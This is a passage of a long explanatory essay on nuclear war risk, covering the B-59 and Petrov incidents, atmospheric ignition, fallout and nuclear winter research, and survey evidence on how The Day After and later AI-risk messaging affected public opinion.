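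Arkhipov therefore had a motive to play the incident down. The other veterans were recalling events from some forty years earlier, and Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, suspects that they told some tall stories. Two books also give different accounts of the captains' orders. Mozgovoi writes that they could fire the nuclear torpedo only on a special order from the defence minister. Peter Huchthausen, a retired American officer, has an admiral telling them to use it if the Americans attacked, but in dialogue he made up. Drent finds Mozgovoi more credible. If Mozgovoi is right, Savitsky would have disobeyed orders by firing it. That makes a launch less likely but doesn't rule one out, since the torpedo was on board and the submarine couldn't contact Moscow.

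Even after a launch, general war would have followed only if the Americans had answered with nuclear weapons and the exchange had spread from the sea to the cities. Nobody knows the real odds, but if there was a one in ten chance that Savitsky would fire and a one in three chance that a launch would lead to general war, the risk that evening was one in thirty, or about 3%. That is as much risk as 33 years at 0.1% a year.

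The senior officer who helped stop Savitsky was not aboard purely by chance, because the brigade's staff had spread themselves among the four submarines. But it was pure chance that a man with a searchlight blocked a ladder at the right moment. If the later accounts are even roughly accurate, B-59 is good evidence that luck played a part. Mueller's point about Soviet intentions doesn't answer this, because Savitsky could have fired without wanting a world war if he believed that one had already begun.

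### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at their command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

That is probably an exaggeration. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where officers at three higher levels, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed it. One of them would very likely have recognised the mistake. More importantly, Soviet strategy was to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was developing the ability to launch during an attack, but even with that ability it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. At worst, a satellite alarm could have led the leadership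 to issue a preliminary command, which prepared the forces for retaliation without ordering it.

Petrov still deserves the praise he has received. The system's designers were proud that it left the assessment to a computer, and it took courage to insist that the computer was wrong. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the alarm, and he could not have known at the time.

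Of the two incidents, the false alarm fits Mueller's view better, because it would have had to get past several safeguards. If each of three levels missed one false alarm in ten, and they failed independently, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But officers looking at the same faulty data and already expecting an attack may well make the same mistake. Safeguards also differ between countries. American forces can launch on warning, before any warhead has landed, which leaves only minutes to find an error.

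### The risk now

Even a perfect estimate of the average risk since 1949 would be a poor guide to the next few years if conditions have changed, and people disagree about whether the changes have raised or lowered the risk. One reader of *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that early-warning systems were probably more reliable than they used to be, but thought that a Chinese move to launch on warning would raise the risk of an accident by at least half.

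Arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) observed in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries without a shared limit for the first time in decades. President Trump had declined President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits, and his administration wants a new agreement to include China.

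On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Putin met President Xi in Shenzhen, and the three declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the meeting a missed opportunity. The association campaigns for disarmament, but its comparison with the past is fair, because the same three countries, with Britain and France, made the same declaration in 2022 and also named a world without nuclear weapons as their goal.

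The best-known summary of the danger is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947. Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the magazine. Midnight on the clock stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the magazine's Science and Security Board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists the board's reasons, including the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, and growing arsenals in China. But the board also considers climate change, biological dangers and AI, so the clock doesn't measure nuclear risk alone.

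The time on the clock is not a probability either. The board does not calculate it from the frequency of false alarms or anything else, and has no rule for turning seconds into a chance of war. The clock stood at 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War, twelve times as far from midnight as it is now, but this does not mean that the danger is now twelve times as great. During the Cuban missile crisis it stood at seven minutes, because the crisis was over before anyone reset it. Taken literally, the clock would put the world almost five times further from catastrophe on the day Savitsky surfaced than it is today. The board's written reasons are more useful than the time on the clock, because a reader can check whether a treaty has lapsed or an arsenal has grown.

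## Could a nuclear war end humanity, and how has the answer changed?

Russell and Schell feared that a nuclear war would kill everyone, but blast and heat alone could not do that. In *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982), Brian Martin, an Australian scientist and peace activist, estimated that a war using most of the world's bombs would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, leaving about nine-tenths of humanity alive. A nuclear war could end humanity only if it also killed people far from any target. Since 1942 scientists have proposed three ways this might happen: the explosions might ignite the atmosphere, cover the world in radioactive dust, or darken the sky with smoke.

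### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Each fusion would release energy and heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, head of the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so he could not rule it out.

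People now cite the episode in arguments about AI. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a 2026 open letter that the bomb's makers thought they might ignite the atmosphere and tested it anyway. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, calls this account false because the scientists had worked out that ignition was impossible. The reply is right about the physics but overstates what anyone knew at the time. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote LA-602, the report that sets out the full argument, in August 1946, a year after the first test. Teller told a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at that test because the scientists had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

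The report compares the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose. To be safe, the three scientists overestimated the gains by assuming that nitrogen nuclei with enough energy would fuse whenever they touched, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought plausible. The air loses energy because fast nuclei pass some of theirs to the surrounding electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen.

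At lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains. The gap narrows as the air gets hotter, but even at about 100 billion degrees the losses are 1.6 times the gains. The reaction would therefore die out at any temperature.

The margin of 1.6 is less alarming than it sounds, because it applies only under conditions that no bomb could have come near. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees, because the particles carrying the energy would escape from a smaller one. The first bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million.

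This second margin matters because weapons scientists made mistakes. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 8 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15 million. A similar error in the fusion rate could have eliminated the margin of 1.6, but not a shortfall of 100 million. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rate in the early 1950s and found it lower than the report had assumed, so the actual error was in the safe direction.

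The 1946 report thus largely settled the matter after the first atomic test but before any test of a hydrogen bomb. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the worry in 1975, and Bethe replied that ignition was impossible, as Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

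Popular accounts often include the odds of disaster that Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project, would accept. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives three in a million, while Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives one in three million. Both figures come from a 1959 magazine interview, and the 1946 report contains no such probability.

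### Fallout and the cobalt bomb

In February 1950, soon after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, four scientists discussed it on American radio. In the transcript, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), Bethe said that the bombs' neutrons would turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, which lasts for thousands of years, and that enough bombs might make life impossible. Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American atomic programme, thought this would take a very large number of bombs, and was more worried about a bomb designed to spread radioactivity.

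Szilard imagined packing a hydrogen bomb with an element that becomes dangerously radioactive when it absorbs neutrons. The explosion would throw the element into the air as dust, which would settle over the whole Earth over the following years. He calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be plenty to kill everybody. He did not name the element, but cobalt fits his description, since its radioactive form, cobalt-60, loses half its radioactivity in a little over five years. Fifty tons of neutrons would make about 3,000 tons of cobalt-60, or five to six grams for every square kilometre of the planet.

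James Arnold of the University of Chicago then checked the idea. A newspaper reported his findings under the headline *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, which overstated them. Arnold thought such a bomb might kill nearly everyone, but he doubted that it could kill everyone. He thought it would take five or ten years of work and cost at least $4 billion.

His doubt has a good physical basis. Szilard's total assumes that the dust spreads evenly, but wind and rain would leave much less of it in some places. About a metre of packed earth also stops more than 99% of cobalt's radiation, so people with shelter and stored food could survive while the dust became less radioactive. Szilard was warning about a weapon that someone would have to build specifically to kill everyone. He did not expect anyone to want to do that, but he feared that a country losing a war might threaten to,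 and that its enemy would not dare to assume it was bluffing.

Weapons tests made it possible to estimate the danger of ordinary fallout. By 1971 governments had exploded more than 500 megatons in the open air (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975) cites a UN estimate that these tests would give people a dose equal to two extra years of natural radiation by 2000. The agency calculated that worldwide fallout from a 10,000-megaton war would cause 1.5 to 30 million cases of cancer and genetic damage over 30 years, affecting at most 0.6% of a population of five billion. It called the idea that fallout would end all life "far-fetched".

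The tests also roughly doubled the share of carbon-14 in the air by the 1960s, without making life impossible. A war could release much more, but the agency's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 for worldwide fallout to kill everyone. Fallout near the explosions is far deadlier, and Martin counted the deaths it would cause as direct deaths.

The agency also compared the rock and soil a war would throw up with the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883, and doubted that dust alone would change the climate much. But it left out the smoke from burning cities. In the same booklet, the agency said that scientists had discovered many of the effects of nuclear weapons by accident.

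### Nuclear winter in the 1980s

In a 1982 special issue of the journal *Ambio* on nuclear war, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires could block much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan were already using models built for volcanic eruptions to study the effects of dust from nuclear explosions, and they added smoke to their calculations.

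*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), often called TTAPS after its authors' initials, found that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25°C. It also found that 100 megatons exploded over cities might be enough to cause a severe freeze. The paper described its results as "necessarily imprecise". In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich (who had written *The Population Bomb*), Sagan and others wrote that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* could not be excluded.

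The TTAPS model was crude even for its time, representing the atmosphere as a single column of air with no seasons and no winds to bring warmth from the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model in *Foreign Affairs*. (Schneider's 1971 projection had overestimated the cooling from aerosols.) Their model included the oceans' heat and let rain wash out some of the smoke. Summer temperatures on northern land fell by about 10 to 15°C, less than half the drop in TTAPS, and recovered sooner. Thompson and Schneider concluded that the apocalyptic version of nuclear winter now had a "vanishingly low level of probability", but they did not dismiss the danger to harvests.

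### Did politics shape the science?

Critics accused the TTAPS team of letting their opposition to nuclear weapons shape the science. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) described the publicity campaign for the findings. Sagan presented them in a popular magazine and at a press conference about two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. He also spoke on television after the film *The Day After*. Sagan (1983) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that governments should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe.

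Politics influenced what scientists chose to study. Martin's 1988 article *Nuclear winter* connects interest in the subject with the revival of the peace movement in the early 1980s. But political motives do not make the findings wrong, and people with other loyalties reached similar ones. According to a National Security Archive account reposted by the blogger ohomen171 (2024), an internal study at Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, found that smoke could cut sunlight by 90% or more and lower temperatures by up to 30°C. The TTAPS team had also circulated a draft to other scientists in the spring of 1983.

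The charge is stronger against Sagan's use of the results. His case for very deep cuts in nuclear arsenals relied on a threshold for climatic catastrophe. Where that threshold lay depended on how much cities would burn and how much soot they would produce, which nobody knew well.

### The Kuwait oil fires

Sagan and Turco were among the scientists who warned in early 1991 that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high into the atmosphere, spread over southern Asia and damage harvests there. Sagan compared the possible effect with that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer" in Europe and North America. Iraqi troops then set more than 600 wells on fire. The smoke made it dark at noon and cooled the land beneath it by several degrees, but very little reached the stratosphere, the dry layer that starts about 10 to 15 kilometres up. Rain and wind removed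 the rest within weeks, and Asia's harvests were not harmed. Sagan later admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

Sagan's forecast about the Kuwaiti oil fires named a date and a place, and it clearly failed. The failure is weaker evidence about nuclear winter, because oil wells burn as hundreds of separate fires, while a bombed city might burn as one fire many kilometres wide, which would send smoke much higher. But Sagan had expected the Kuwaiti smoke to rise as the sun warmed it, and the same process lifts the soot in nuclear winter models, so his error was a good reason to doubt how well anyone could predict how high smoke would rise.

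### From targets to harvests

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, reviews each step by which nuclear explosions could lead to famine. Its committee ran no models of its own and did not consider fallout.

Estimates of the damage start with the size of the war. The committee proposed that modellers start with wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of large warheads. Some also assumed that countries would fire everything they had, but the committee thought they were more likely to fire about half. Targets matter as much as numbers, because an attack on missile silos in open country burns far less than an attack on cities.

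The flash from a nuclear explosion and the damage to buildings both start fires, though the blast can also put flames out. Many small fires may then merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air sucks in wind from every side. The 1945 atomic bombings caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. Nobody knows how readily a modern city would burn this way, since its buildings contain different materials and may collapse into rubble that burns slowly. Scientists also know little about how much soot a burning city gives off.

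How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot can stay there for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which carries it higher. Satellites recorded smoke from Canadian forest fires rising through the stratosphere in this way in 2017 (Schiff, *Nuclear Winter Update*). So soot can lift itself, but it is still uncertain how much soot from a burning city would first get high enough to do so.

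The physics is best established for what would happen if the soot reached the stratosphere. Several million tonnes of black soot there would block sunlight and cool the surface, the land quickly and the oceans more slowly. Volcanic eruptions have confirmed that particles at that height cool the Earth. How much the soot would cool it, and for how long, is less certain because that depends on how large the particles grow and how soon they fall.

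Harvests are sensitive to cooling. The 1975 Academy study noted that a drop of just 1°C would end commercial wheat growing in Canada. But most modern crop research is about gradual warming, and the committee found few models of sudden cooling. The number of deaths is even harder to predict, because it depends on whether governments share food, keep trade going and stay in power.

These uncertainties multiply. Suppose that estimates of the area burned, the fuel in it, the soot per tonne of fuel and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere could each be wrong by a factor of two. If all four were wrong by that much in the same direction, the true amount of soot behind an estimate of 5 million tonnes could be about 0.3 million or 80 million.

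### Modern estimates of famine

From 2007, Alan Robock, Toon and their colleagues re-examined nuclear winter with modern climate models. They simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, which they estimated would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the world cooled by about 1.25°C for several years. With 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, it cooled by 7 to 8°C, more than in the last ice age. Soot stayed up for years in these models, much longer than in TTAPS, because sunlight heated it and made it rise higher. Thompson and Schneider's milder result had depended partly on the soot clearing quickly.

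Lili Xia and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, carried the calculation through to food in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. These are four of their scenarios, for a world of 6.7 billion people:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
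| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Xia and colleagues took the amounts of soot as given. They assumed that all countries stop trading food, that each country feeds as many people as it can and lets the rest starve, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. Trade or hardier crops would save many people. On the other hand, they assumed that farmers still had fuel and fertiliser, and they left out fallout and ozone damage. Their largest scenario involves more than twice as many weapons as the largest war the National Academies committee proposed. The numbers are therefore estimates for specific scenarios, not forecasts of what a nuclear war would do.

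### The dispute over soot

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos challenged the estimates of how much a war between India and Pakistan would cool the climate. They simulated the fire itself, using a suburb of Atlanta as a stand-in for the target, rather than assuming how high the soot would rise. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the cooling was slight. Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the suburb had too little to burn, that the simulated wind was too strong for a firestorm, and that the simulation ended too early. Reisner's team replied that denser fuel did not change their main conclusion.

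In 2020, a Livermore group led by Benjamin Wagman published a result between the two. In their simulations, when the targets had little fuel, the smoke stayed low and had almost no effect on the climate. With dense fuel, it reached the stratosphere and blocked sunlight for about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in some earlier models. This suggests that much of the disagreement is over how much fuel real cities contain, which researchers could measure. The suburb does not represent the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities well, but Robock and Toon have not shown that those centres would produce the firestorms on which their scenarios depend.

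The National Academies committee did not choose a side. It found relatively large uncertainty about fires, soot and the effects on society. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same cases, as climate scientists do. When it presented its findings, it urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, still describes scientists as divided.

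### Catastrophe without extinction

If Reisner is right about soot, a war between India and Pakistan would kill tens of millions of people but would not starve the rest of the world. If Robock and Toon are right, even that war could cause a global famine, and a war between the United States and Russia could kill most people alive. Organised society might well then collapse in many countries. But about a billion people still have food in the worst scenario in the table, and Australia and New Zealand could feed their populations.

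In 2012 Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the 2007 simulations, told the researcher Carl Shulman that the chance of nobody surviving the 150-million-tonne scenario was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. This was his personal judgement rather than a model result, and he assumed that the war had already happened and produced all the soot. Researchers at RAND who later studied whether AI could cause human extinction also doubted that a nuclear war would cause it.

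Oman's estimate could be too low, because nobody has modelled the cold together with fallout, ozone loss, epidemics and the collapse of governments. But to end humanity, these effects together would have to kill the people in every refuge, including islands in the southern hemisphere where the sea would moderate the cold and fishing could supplement the harvest.

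## Did films about nuclear war change opinion or policy?

Most people get their picture of nuclear war from films and television rather than from scientific studies. The most widely watched of these films is *The Day After*, which the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people saw it, a record for a television film. Researchers knew weeks ahead that a huge audience would see its warning on the same evening, so several teams arranged to question people before and after the broadcast.

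### What people expected

The film follows ordinary people in and around Kansas City, Missouri, and Lawrence, Kansas, where the countryside has many missile silos. A farming family is preparing for a wedding when a crisis over Germany turns into a nuclear war. Squatters kill the farmer, his daughter dies from radiation, and a dying doctor searches the ruins of Kansas City for his home.

ABC called *The Day After* apolitical. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, doubts this because the film's writer had relied on works about the horrors of nuclear war, many by disarmament campaigners, including Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". He was referring to the Reagan administration's claims that people could survive a nuclear war. One defence official had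 said everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, who wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals, obtained copies of the film in advance and organised viewing parties. One of them boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that the film would help the freeze campaign. William Rusher, the publisher of National Review, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". The White House was worried enough to prepare a media plan, which Underwood (2011), in *The Apocalypse will be Televised*, found in the Reagan Library's records. Under the plan, officials would repeat the case for deterrence, and senior members of the government would go on television to reassure the public.

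### What the surveys found

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not shift. The one surprising change was a rise in support for Reagan, similar to the rise presidents often get in a crisis. Other news is unlikely to have affected the comparison because the two sets of calls were only hours apart, but the survey could only detect people's first reactions.

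Two other teams surveyed people over a longer period. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman questioned the same people before and after the film. They became gloomier about medical care, food supplies, the number of survivors and the chance of rebuilding the country after a nuclear war, but their views on policy did not change. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People thought more about nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and were less keen to survive it. They were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

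The psychologist Susan Fiske brought these and many smaller studies together in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She concluded that the film's main effect was on salience, or how much the issue was on people's minds, rather than on what they thought should be done about it. The extra attention faded after several weeks. More than a dozen reports, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, found no effect on people's views on nuclear policy. An earlier study of a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki had found the same pattern.

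Some viewers may have changed their minds despite these results. A poll of 1,000 people can't reliably detect a shift of two percentage points, which among 100 million viewers would be two million people. But both the campaigners and their opponents had expected a much larger shift. The expected panic did not happen either, and the telephone lines set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

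Fiske gives several reasons why opinions held steady. About 77% of Americans already supported a freeze if the Soviet Union joined in, so that figure had limited room to rise. About 70% already rated their own chances in a nuclear war as poor. The film also did not discuss policy. It showed that nuclear war would be horrible, but people who wanted fewer weapons because they saw them as the danger already believed that, as did people who wanted more because they thought weapons prevented war. The film could badly shake viewers without helping them choose between these views.

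Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme interviewed about the film. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought it would shake people out of their complacency. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda to make Americans disarm. The families agreed on the film's message, and neither changed its opinion about nuclear weapons.

### Where the accounts conflict

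Researchers disagree about whether the film made people feel less able to prevent a nuclear war. Fiske reports essentially no change, while Schofield and Pavelchak found a decline. Fiske was summarising many studies that asked different questions, and a modest decline in one household survey could easily disappear in such a summary. She knew an earlier paper by Schofield and Pavelchak on the film, so she had not simply overlooked their work.

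The disagreement matters because Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from other people in thinking often about nuclear war and believing that citizens could help to prevent it. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, the film encouraged such thoughts but undermined that belief. It is odd, then, that they also found more people intending to act, but telling an interviewer so is easy. According to Fiske, the people who contacted anti-nuclear groups after the film mainly wanted information.

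Accounts of the calls to the White House also differ. Overpeck writes that there were so many that the switchboard operators needed a day to count them. Fiske writes that the film produced no flood of calls or letters to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers. Neither gives a number for the White House, so both could be describing the same calls. Overpeck writes that ABC reported about 1,000 calls, mostly in favour of the film, which is about one for every 100,000 viewers. Even if the White House had received ten times as many, that would be about one call for every 10,000 viewers.

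### Why the coverage mattered more than the film

People who had not watched *The Day After* also thought more about nuclear war after it aired, so Fiske attributes most of the temporary rise in attention to the publicity. Newspapers and magazines had discussed the film for weeks, psychiatrists had warned people not to watch it alone, and campaigners had appeared on well over a hundred television programmes. Feldman and Sigelman found that people thought more about the issue if they had read about the film or talked about it with others.

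Viewers and non-viewers may also have changed together because of other news. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of talks in Geneva on nuclear missiles in Europe. Anyone Schofield and Pavelchak questioned after that date had probably heard about the walkout, which could have made people gloomier whether or not they had seen the film. The same-night telephone survey avoids this problem, but it can't show what happened in the following weeks.

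The publicity also gave the government a chance to say what the film meant. Immediately after the broadcast, ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who said that the only reason to have nuclear weapons was to make sure nobody used them. Reagan had approved of this approach. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" as an argument for existing policy. This may help explain why his support rose that night, although the rise that Crossen and colleagues found could also reflect a more general wish to back the president in frightening times.

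### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

The film could have affected policy by changing the president's opinions, even if the public's stayed the same. Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast*, in an episode with Meyer, credits the film with changing how Reagan thought about nuclear war and so helping to change history. Meyer has said it may have helped prevent a nuclear war. Far Out's *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War* links his claim to the treaty that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by 1991.

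Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public saw it. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1983) wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". People who think the film changed him often quote those words, but he also wrote that the country had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure that a nuclear war never happened. The film clearly upset him, but like the Levys, he drew from it the conclusion he already held. His entry for the day of the broadcast doesn't mention *The Day After*, though it does mention an Errol Flynn film he watched that afternoon.

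Reagan's diary entry for 18 November is the best evidence of a change that autumn. He wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack, and he and Shultz discussed new ways of talking to Moscow. However, he did not connect this idea with the film. On the same day he attended a briefing on American plans for a nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". If he was becoming more worried about nuclear war, the briefing is at least as likely a cause as a film he had seen more than five weeks earlier.

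Reagan also wrote about the film in his memoirs. In Overpeck's summary, it showed him that nobody could win a nuclear war. When he later realised that some military people on both sides thought otherwise, he ordered faster work on a planned missile defence. He had announced that plan in March 1983, before he saw the film, so at most the film made him more eager to pursue it. The diary is better evidence of his reaction because he wrote it at the time. By the time he wrote the memoirs, he knew about the treaty and may have looked for its origins.

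Reagan's policy on missiles did not change. The United States still deployed new Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union did not return to arms talks for more than a year. The 1987 treaty removed those missiles, but Reagan had argued from the start that deploying them would push the Soviets to negotiate, so he could have signed it without seeing the film. The treaty also needed a willing Soviet leader, and Gorbachev did not take power until 1985. A scholar interviewed in Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* thinks people tend to assume that the film had a special influence on Reagan because he had been a Hollywood actor. The film may well have deepened his dislike of nuclear war, but nobody has identified an arms control decision that he would have made differently without it.

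### Other disaster films

The British film *Threads* (1984) shows a nuclear attack on Sheffield and the years afterwards, including a nuclear winter. It is bleaker than the American film *The Day After* and is reputed to have terrified its audience. That is poor evidence that it changed anyone's politics, since *The Day After* also frightened many people who kept their opinions.

Films about climate change seem to have affected their viewers more than films about nuclear war did. The American researcher Anthony Leiserowitz studied *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming sets off a sudden ice age. He found that people who had seen it were more worried about climate change, and more willing to do something about it, than people who had not. People who see such a film may already be more worried, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for that. National opinion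 hardly moved, because most adults did not see the film. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that people became more willing to cut their emissions after watching Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. Gore told his audience what they could do, which *The Day After* did not, and fewer of his viewers may have had settled views on the subject.

### AI warnings and their audiences

Some people now hope that a film can do for AI what they believe *The Day After* did for nuclear war. Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist, appears in the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. According to Netflix Junkie's *'The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After'* (2026), he cited the earlier film as a model because 100 million Americans watched it at the same time and felt the horror of nuclear war instead of just thinking about it. He wants viewers of the documentary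 to reject a future in which a handful of very rich people decide what happens to humanity, and that fear is more about power than extinction.

The record of 1983 suggests that Harris can expect people to think more about AI for a few weeks, but not to change their minds about policy. Even the extra attention may be harder to get. *The Day After* aired when three networks dominated American television, and much of its effect came from weeks of coverage that also reached people who never watched it. A documentary in 2026 has far more competition, and the people who choose to see it are probably already interested in AI.

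But opinions about AI may be less settled than opinions about nuclear weapons were in 1983, so warnings might have more influence. Three recent studies test parts of this idea using different methods.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI is already causing, as some critics fear. In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or nothing.

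The warnings about humanity's survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about the same as if one reader in four had moved up a point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the warnings distracted people from AI's present harms. In one experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction, but the result did not recur when the team tested it again with more people. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than to threaten humanity's survival.

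This study gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect of the three, because random assignment meant the groups differed only in what they had read. But people answered just after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or what years of such headlines would do. They also don't settle the critics' complaint that extinction warnings take up journalists' and politicians' time, since it is easier for a reader to worry about two issues at once than for a parliament to debate them.

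Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which warnings would move people to act. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other groups.

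This result is useful to a campaigner who has room for only one message. But a forced ranking always puts something last, even if every message is persuasive, so it does not show that warnings of extinction have no effect. The team also did not check whether anyone went on to sign a petition or write to a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message could lower its average. The mental health theme scored much lower because of one message about an AI therapist.

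Trippenbach and colleagues explain their result partly by arguing that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation for AI. It doesn't easily account for the great many people who chose to watch *The Day After*, a film about their own deaths. They reply in a footnote that the film changed both opinion and policy because people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities. The surveys don't support the claim that it changed opinion, and the study by Schofield and Pavelchak that they cite elsewhere for the film's influence measured attention, feelings and intentions. Their advice to make warnings concrete may still be sound, but *The Day After* was very concrete and did not change views on policy.

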